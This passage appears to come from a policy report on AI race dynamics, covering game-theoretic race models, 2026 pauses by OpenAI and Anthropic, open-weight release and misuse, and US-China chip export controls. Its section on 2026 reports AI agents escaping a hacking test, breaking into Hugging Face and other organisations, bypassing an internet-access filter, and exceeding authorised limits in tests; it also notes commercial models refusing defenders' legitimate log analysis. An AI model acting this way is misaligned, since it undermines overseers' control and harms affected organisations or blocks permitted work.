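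| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When everyone's capability is known, this happens only because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. A newcomer far behind the runner-up makes no difference, so a developer that merely obtains an old model would not make the leader less careful. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. At µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

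Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. But the table shows that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why information can raise or lower the risk. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. In their model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

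A more recent model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026), supports the worry about extra competitors. In it, an industry that splits the same resources among more developers puts a larger share of those resources into speed. Both this model and *Racing to the Precipice* assume that developers choose only once, which is a weakness because real developers can watch their rivals, stop, and start again.

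### When catching up can reduce the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, a preliminary draft) models two states that each want to be the first to deploy a powerful technology. In each period, either state may come to understand the technology a little better, and each decides whether to deploy now or wait and, if it deploys, how ambitious a version to use. A more ambitious version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

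In one of the paper's numerical examples, a state that deploys the most powerful AI system it knows how to build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster per deployment. If its knowledge advances one more step, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, and the chance falls to 1%. So a state that is behind and takes this risk is more dangerous than one that has caught up.

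A laggard deploys an inferior version before catching up only if it badly wants to avoid losing and that version has a reasonable chance of winning. A laggard that cares less about losing, or is too far behind, waits until it draws level and then deploys, so catching up raises the risk. The public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same two cases. As the gap closes, the danger can therefore go from low when the laggard has no hope of winning, to highest when it has a chance but is still behind, to lower again when it is level, rather than rise steadily.

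Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety methods can backfire. In another example, with low enmity, cutting the risk of each all-out attempt from 21% to 16% raises the total risk, because both sides then use their most powerful versions at every stage. The total falls again only once the technology is much safer. Published safety research therefore may not always help, although this concern applies only where developers would otherwise have held back.

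A little experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose in each round between a safe step forward and an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers' planned tests found no effect. Players were as reckless with a 90% limit as with a 60% one, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

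Looking through the data afterwards, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players made more unsafe choices when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just made one. The effect of the opponent's choice was consistent across all versions of their analysis. The effect of being behind was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game provides little evidence about a disaster that everyone would share.

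### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also deliberately share knowledge with a laggard in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In the paper's model, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it passes on an older one. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing. Accidents also become less likely because only one side is trying out new technology.

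Paying the laggard to stop would not work as well as sharing discoveries with it. The laggard would know that the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal. In one example, the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Very large gaps can also prevent a race in this model. If ordinary AI progress isn't profitable enough, a distant laggard gives up, though this hardly fits an industry in which followers already earn money from weaker models. If accidents are harmful enough compared with those profits, the leader keeps sharing even with a distant laggard to prevent it from causing more accidents.

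Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies would slow down without any contract or government. In their model, each company chooses a speed of advance between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a speed g below 1. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

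The outcome depends on h, the constant rate of disaster from racing at full speed. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint is impossible because either company would do better by racing. If h is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is unstable because a company would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between those values, either racing or restraint can last. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, this range is 0.5 to 1.

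Suppose h is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If its rival keeps racing, the leader's expected profit on the paper's scale is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it is willing to wait, and the two then advance together only as fast as safety knowledge grows. In this case the leader gives up its lead and the outcome is safer, but this depends mostly on whether the leader trusts its rival to slow down too.

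Secrecy makes this harder. If companies can see each other's models only after release, one can break the agreement and build a lead before the other notices. In most of the middle range, restraint then lasts only if that delay is short enough. This conflicts with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to what they learn, which is closer to how AI companies behave. But they also assume that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so their analysis can't show whether a leader would use extra months to make its system safer.

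### What the leading developers did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is good evidence that a narrow lead makes a developer less willing to bind itself in advance. It doesn't prove that Anthropic did less safety work afterwards, or that it would have kept the old pledge when doing so became difficult.

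Both leaders nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it said in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

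So a narrow lead doesn't rule out a pause, but these pauses were partial and gave up little ground. The leaders' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 14 points a year, so even a complete two-week stop would have set OpenAI back by about half a point. Anthropic was also holding some work back that summer, so OpenAI risked less than if it had paused alone.

OpenAI gave up more in September. After an agent in training got around a filter meant to restrict its internet access, the company announced it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's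 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had released a new model less than a week before the Reuters report.

This is the best counterexample to the claim that developers in a close race can't risk restraint. But OpenAI acted after visible failures, while politicians were investigating it, and it had a commercial reason to act because a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product. The race models are mostly about dangers that a developer can't yet see clearly, where caution brings no such reward. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence of how developers would respond to those dangers, and nobody knows how much longer either company would have paused with a year's lead.

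In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis expressed support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort.

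Anthropic was willing to take the easier step alone but wanted other companies to join it in the harder one, slowing down, as the argument about leads would predict. The evaluators could make slowing down easier by letting each company find out sooner if the other speeds up. But an essay and some endorsements do not amount to a slowdown, and the companies have other motives. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies already in front. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of those measures limits how fast a company may train its next model.

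### Misuse depends on who else can get a model

A model in many hands can do harm even if its developer took every precaution. Withholding it delays people who have no other way to get similar abilities, and these may not be the people a government worries about most. Commey, whose model of withholding is a single-author preprint, calculates how much open release adds to each group's expected ability after t years:

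gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the group's combined rate of finding an adequate substitute by other routes. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates over a period of one year and sets q to 1 for every group.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Gain from open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
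| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Defenders gain more from the model's release than sophisticated attackers do, because they were less likely to get a substitute without it. That doesn't settle whether to release the model, because the calculation measures ability, not harm. If the model were 29% more useful to attackers than to defenders, attackers would gain more. Commey's baseline assumes it is somewhat more useful to attackers, which brings the gains closer together, at 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

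Harm from opportunists could easily outweigh the difference. Suppose one unit of ability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated attackers cause. Open release is then ahead by 0.11 units before counting the opportunists. If they do more than about a ninth as much harm per unit as the sophisticated attackers, release makes things worse overall. But open models also have other valuable uses, and thousands of independent defenders may protect more systems than one company could with the same ability.

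All the rates are assumptions. Commey varied 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations, and open release with default safeguards came out best in 44% of them, compared with 18% for permanently controlled access. With wider input ranges, the two were almost level, at 33% and 32%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. The analysis suggests that the best policy depends on how quickly each group can find a substitute, which nobody has measured.

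Staged release is a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first. It protects people only if those defenders use the model before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, where defenders need about five months on average, a six-month head start succeeds 60% of the time. A twelve-month head start succeeds 70% of the time, and an unlimited one only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 took 264 days from the announcement to the full model. The two Brown students had published their copy about two and a half months before the full release, so the rest of the delay could not have kept a comparable model from anyone.

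The break-in at Hugging Face shows why defenders may want a model they can run themselves. The company's staff needed help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Commey points out that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it isn't clear how much GLM-5.2 sped up the response. The attack came from an unreleased model, so withholding that model had not made it safe.

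Few opportunists or small hospitals could run the full Kimi K3 themselves, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for it. Paying a hosting company to run a model is easier. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that Commey cites. These figures cover only model use, not the labour or skill that an attack requires.

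### Scrutiny, safety research and power

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. They can repeat a test on exactly the same model, look at its internal calculations and train it further to see what changes. An outsider, not the developer Moonshot, reported that Kimi K3 often called itself Claude. But outsiders can't learn from the weights how a company guards its unreleased models.

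Some safety research would be almost impossible without access to weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a team that included researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from the training data of several models. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

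The researchers used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Older and smaller models are therefore still useful for safety research, even though spreading them hardly affects the contest to build transformative AI. But methods that work at this size may not work on the strongest models, which independent researchers usually can't test in the same way.

The spread of GPT-3-class models could also prevent one company, or one faction within a government, from controlling TAI alone. A company with a long lead has more time for safety work, but it also has more power over customers, competitors and eventually the state. In his paper on openness, Bostrom thought it might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but warned it could intensify the race. Commey adds that withholding a model protects its owner's subscription income and hold over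 users, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Controlled access also lets a provider monitor people or refuse to serve them.

Open models are only a partial check on such power because they are months behind, and a company that had automated its own research might use those months to get too far ahead for them to catch up. Several organisations able to train models near the frontier would be a stronger check, but they would also be the kind of close competitors that increase the danger in the race models. Outside evaluators and enforceable limits on what a leader may do with its system would address the concentration of power without shortening anyone's lead, provided the leader can't ignore them.

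More holders also make it more likely that one of them is careless or malicious. If each has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster with a sufficiently dangerous model, the combined annual risk is about 2% with two independent holders and 18% with twenty. The 1% is an invented figure. The real one is surely far lower for a GPT-3-class model, and is unknown for a system that could design weapons or run its own research.

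A developer can still release a model it has withheld too long, but it can't recall copies of a dangerous model it has released, and sophisticated users can remove the model's safeguards. This is a good reason to delay opening a model with new abilities until outsiders have tested it and defenders have had time to prepare, though not to withhold a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

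## What does the spread change between the United States and China, and can controls slow it?

Because know-how spreads, the United States can't expect to be the only country with a new kind of model for much more than half a year. Controls can probably lengthen that period by some months. Limits on chips have the largest effect, but Washington has changed them so often since January 2025 that their effect is hard to measure.

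### Is a national lead worth protecting?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligent AI to give whichever country had it first a decisive military advantage. He thought the methods then under development in American labs were worth as much as a far larger computing cluster, and that the labs guarded them so badly that China could easily steal them. He also wanted the lead for safety, so that the country in front would have time to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

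In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree about the stakes but think an open bid for dominance would itself be dangerous. They expect a state that sees a rival close to such a system to sabotage it, first through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their non-proliferation measures for chips and model weights are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue groups, against whom deterrence doesn't work.

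In his 2024 essay on open models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that China would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly deprive small companies and universities of them. On this view, wide access is a protection because it keeps any single company or government from having abilities that everyone else lacks.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by using a general-purpose technology throughout their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of ordinary engineers who could use new machinery in many industries. Ding calls this diffusion, by which he means adoption by users, not the spread of models and methods between developers.

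Faster adoption can outweigh a lead in developing models. Suppose the United States has a new model seven months before China and needs 24 months to put it to work in its factories and armed forces. If China also needs 24 months, it finishes seven months after the United States. If China needs only 12, it finishes 19 months after the United States first had the model, which is five months before the United States finishes.

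Beijing seems to take adoption seriously. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* says Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, and found officials encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. Whether the best general model is American matters little to a factory that needs a small model for one task.

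Ding's argument is strongest if AI develops like electricity, over decades. It is weaker if automated research lets the leader pull away within a year or two, because the follower would then have no time to win through better adoption. Aschenbrenner's case depends on something like that happening, but the leaders' measured progress doesn't clearly show it so far.

### What could a government do with a few months?

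The best example is hacking. In the podcast essay *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, describes Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns and expects China to have an equal within months. In that time, American agencies and companies could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and the repairs would still be useful after China caught up. American spies could also use the model to break into foreign networks and stay there.

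A government gets these benefits only if the company that owns the model cooperates and officials act quickly. A lead of a few months is worth much less for a weapon that takes years to design, test and buy. The other side can also still use its slightly older models, which may be good enough for most military planning and intelligence work.

According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". His estimate fits the measurements, but his conclusion follows only if the US government can use each month for something that China can't undo by catching up.

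A narrow gap gives both governments a reason to hurry. Americans who oppose slowing down argue that China wouldn't slow down too, and that an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful technology in history. A narrow gap also makes theft more attractive, because a follower with chips and skilled engineers can immediately use what it steals. China could save roughly seven months by stealing the best released American model, and more by stealing an unreleased one.

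A narrow gap could help or hinder negotiation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks it gets in the way, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Neither side then wants to freeze the current positions. But a gap of several years would also discourage a deal, because the leader would have little reason to bargain and the other country would have little to offer.

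### Open models as foreign policy

China's government presents openness as an alternative to American control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. The action plan China published there supports open-source communities. This position suits China, which is behind, because open models attract users who would otherwise choose the strongest closed model.

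Companies have their own reasons to release models openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a developer only temporarily when technology changes quickly, and that the lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. Openness also suits a company short of chips, because users run the model on their own machines. But openness is a poor way to make money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

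The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise treated open models as strategically valuable, because whoever makes the most popular ones may set the standards that others build on. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a policy that combines bans on government purchases with technical defences and support for American open models. A general ban would be hard to enforce because people have already downloaded the weights.

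The spread makes countries that build no leading models less dependent on those that do, and competition between the United States and China lowers the prices they pay. A Brazilian ministry or an Indonesian bank that holds a model's weights can keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or the developer decides. But these countries still need chips to run models, and they need American permission to get the best ones.

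They also bear risks they had no part in creating. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, VOA reports. Australia is not part of the warning system that the United States and China are now planning.

### The talks since September 2026

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they couldn't agree on a name for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred word for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two announcements are otherwise almost the same, and in both the governments promised another exchange in or by November. Berkowitz (2026) also reported that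 timetable in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Discussing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

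The channel's usefulness depends on those details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the United States couldn't tell whether the attack was deliberate, a quick and credible explanation from Beijing might prevent retaliation.

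Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back at the same summit (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

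That would go further than the November 2024 statement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this account comes from one official describing a conversation. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone switched the system on. Neither country can easily check the other's weapons.

The talks don't slow the spread of models, and neither government has proposed that they should. The talks may still reduce the chance that an accident turns into a conflict, which is useful however large the gap is. They will probably continue for a while, since the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

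### Why Cottier put compute first

Cottier's study recommended that people who want to slow the spread of dangerous AI focus more on compute than on data or algorithmic insights. He expected developers to keep needing more compute even if AI development changed greatly, and he thought compute was the easiest of the three to govern. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, which they can't do with ideas. He also recommended putting some effort into data and insights, without ranking the two.

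He also advised acting when developers train models rather than when people use them. For a GPT-3-class model, he estimated that the largest practical use would take about 20% as much compute as development, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%. Fewer organisations can afford development than use, so there are fewer to watch. That argument has weakened since 2022 because reasoning models and agents use far more compute per run. A chip limit now also restricts how many customers a developer can serve and how many automated researchers it can run.

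He also proposed that leading developers privately discuss how to limit disclosure of key insights, offer controlled access to large new datasets instead of publishing them, and spend more on security. Rethink Priorities presented all of these as probably worth doing, but only after further study.

### Two years of changing chip rules

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Of the main changes since January 2025, some have tightened the restrictions and others have loosened them.

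| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for some model weights |
| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then allows it again |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Trump says that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers |
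| January 2026 | The department starts judging H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping these chips to China |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. It could be sold to China only if shipments there did not exceed half of the seller's shipments to American customers and an outside laboratory in the United States tested the chips. The US government also took a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). The stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned. Trump has since suggested that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three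 years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

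Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the sales, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is only $4,000 each, and such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If eight companies had bought 10,000 chips each, the price would have been $30,000 per chip, which is much more plausible. The 600,000 may include chips that nobody had paid for yet, or the figure may be wrong.

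Ten thousand H200s still provide significant computing power. At 40% of full speed, they could perform 4E+25 operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training o1, in about four months. They could train a GPT-3-class model in less than a day.

Nvidia gave no reason for stopping its chip shipments to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said only that the company was no longer shipping the chips and had left them out of its forecasts (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, the former chief executive and leading advocate of selling to China, had left the week before. Demand was also uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had already largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

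### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. As exports to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this appeared to be legal because an October 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting.

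The new rule directly covers renting. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,840. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or the same number of H200s, which have the same peak speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

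| Training run | Compute | Time on 750 H100s at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14E+23 FLOP | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4E+24 FLOP | 5 months |
| OpenAI's o1 (a guess) | 4E+25 FLOP | over 4 years |

Under the rule, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train a GPT-3-class model in under two weeks, but not enough to compete with the leaders. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between them. It could rent less than the limit at several unconnected sites, but training one model across them would be slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

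The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The owner of a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence, even if the original chip sale was legal (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The effect therefore won't show in Chinese models for some time.

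Enforcement may be difficult. Suppliers have to find out who owns their customers' customers, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so a company could claim it was renting chips for those. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate the practice. The department now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

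The Commerce Department has to enforce the rule but did not write it. The department's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia exports. Meanwhile, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told the news site The Information (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A Chinese developer planning several years ahead can't know which part of the American government will prevail, so it has a good reason not to rely on American chips.

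### Have chip controls widened the gap?

80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's and argues that Chinese developers keep up only with American help. Export controls can't explain all of the difference, because Chinese AI companies earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic that they would probably have bought fewer chips even in a free market.

The arithmetic of catching up also shows how much time a control can add. If it divides a follower's compute by k, and g is again the yearly growth factor of effective compute, the extra lag in months is

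12 × ln k / ln g

The table assumes that, apart from the cut, compute grows fivefold a year on both sides. It uses three of the published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves.

| Cut in the follower's compute | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months |
| Three quarters | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |
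| Nine tenths | 10.2 months | 8.1 months | 6.3 months |

Halving China's compute would add two or three months to its lag behind the United States. Even a 90% cut would add less than a year, as long as the remaining compute kept growing. Controls that stopped Chinese compute from growing would delay China much more, because the gap would widen every year.

With the middle estimate of efficiency, a 16-fold difference in compute should produce a lag of nearly ten months. The measured lag is mostly shorter, perhaps partly because Chinese developers use chips that are missing from the count.

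The record of China's lag shows little about whether the controls slowed its progress. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and it was still about that long in 2026, although the controls had been in place since 2022. Without them, the lag might have disappeared, or Chinese companies, which had started later, might have followed much the same path.

Chinese technology executives say the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Both men have an interest in looser controls, but Lau's remark is worth taking seriously because executives usually prefer to tell investors that a restriction won't matter.

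The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on banned Blackwell chips. If so, Chinese developers still preferred American chips to domestic ones, and the controls had serious gaps. The patterns don't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them in Malaysia, which appeared to be legal at the time. The November rule would stop the renting but do little about smuggling.

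The argument that chip scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient is partly true. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, but it would have had a reason to save money anyway, and richer American companies can also use its published methods. These efficiency gains weaken the effect of chip controls without giving China an advantage.

The controls' effect on China's chip industry may last longer. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to make Chinese companies buy domestic processors, and James argues that the American chips arrived too late to win back the market. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls guaranteed its chip makers customers who had no other supplier. Beijing kept its own limits after Washington relaxed its ban, which suggests that lifting the controls now wouldn't restore China's dependence on American suppliers.

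American companies pay part of the cost of export controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44–62 billion, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said it would have no effect because other customers are waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule mostly redirects chips to other buyers, possibly the leading American developers.

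The controls also burden other countries. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips, with an exception for companies based in the United States that report their shipments. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These countries now have more reason to welcome Chinese chips when those are good enough.

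China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). Its commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The Shenzhen meeting still took place three days after Washington announced the rule, so the dispute has not yet ended the talks on AI safety.

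### Security and secrecy

Security against theft delays only the few governments able to steal a model, and it has no effect on models that developers publish. Nobody has measured the delay, but preventing the theft of the best released American model could delay such a government by up to about seven months. Security is unusual among these measures because it takes nothing away from customers or other countries.

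Security controls slow a company's own research if they stop researchers from seeing one another's code or running experiments freely. Strict vetting by nationality could do more harm. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and an American lab that refused to hire them would lose talent to its competitors, including Chinese ones.

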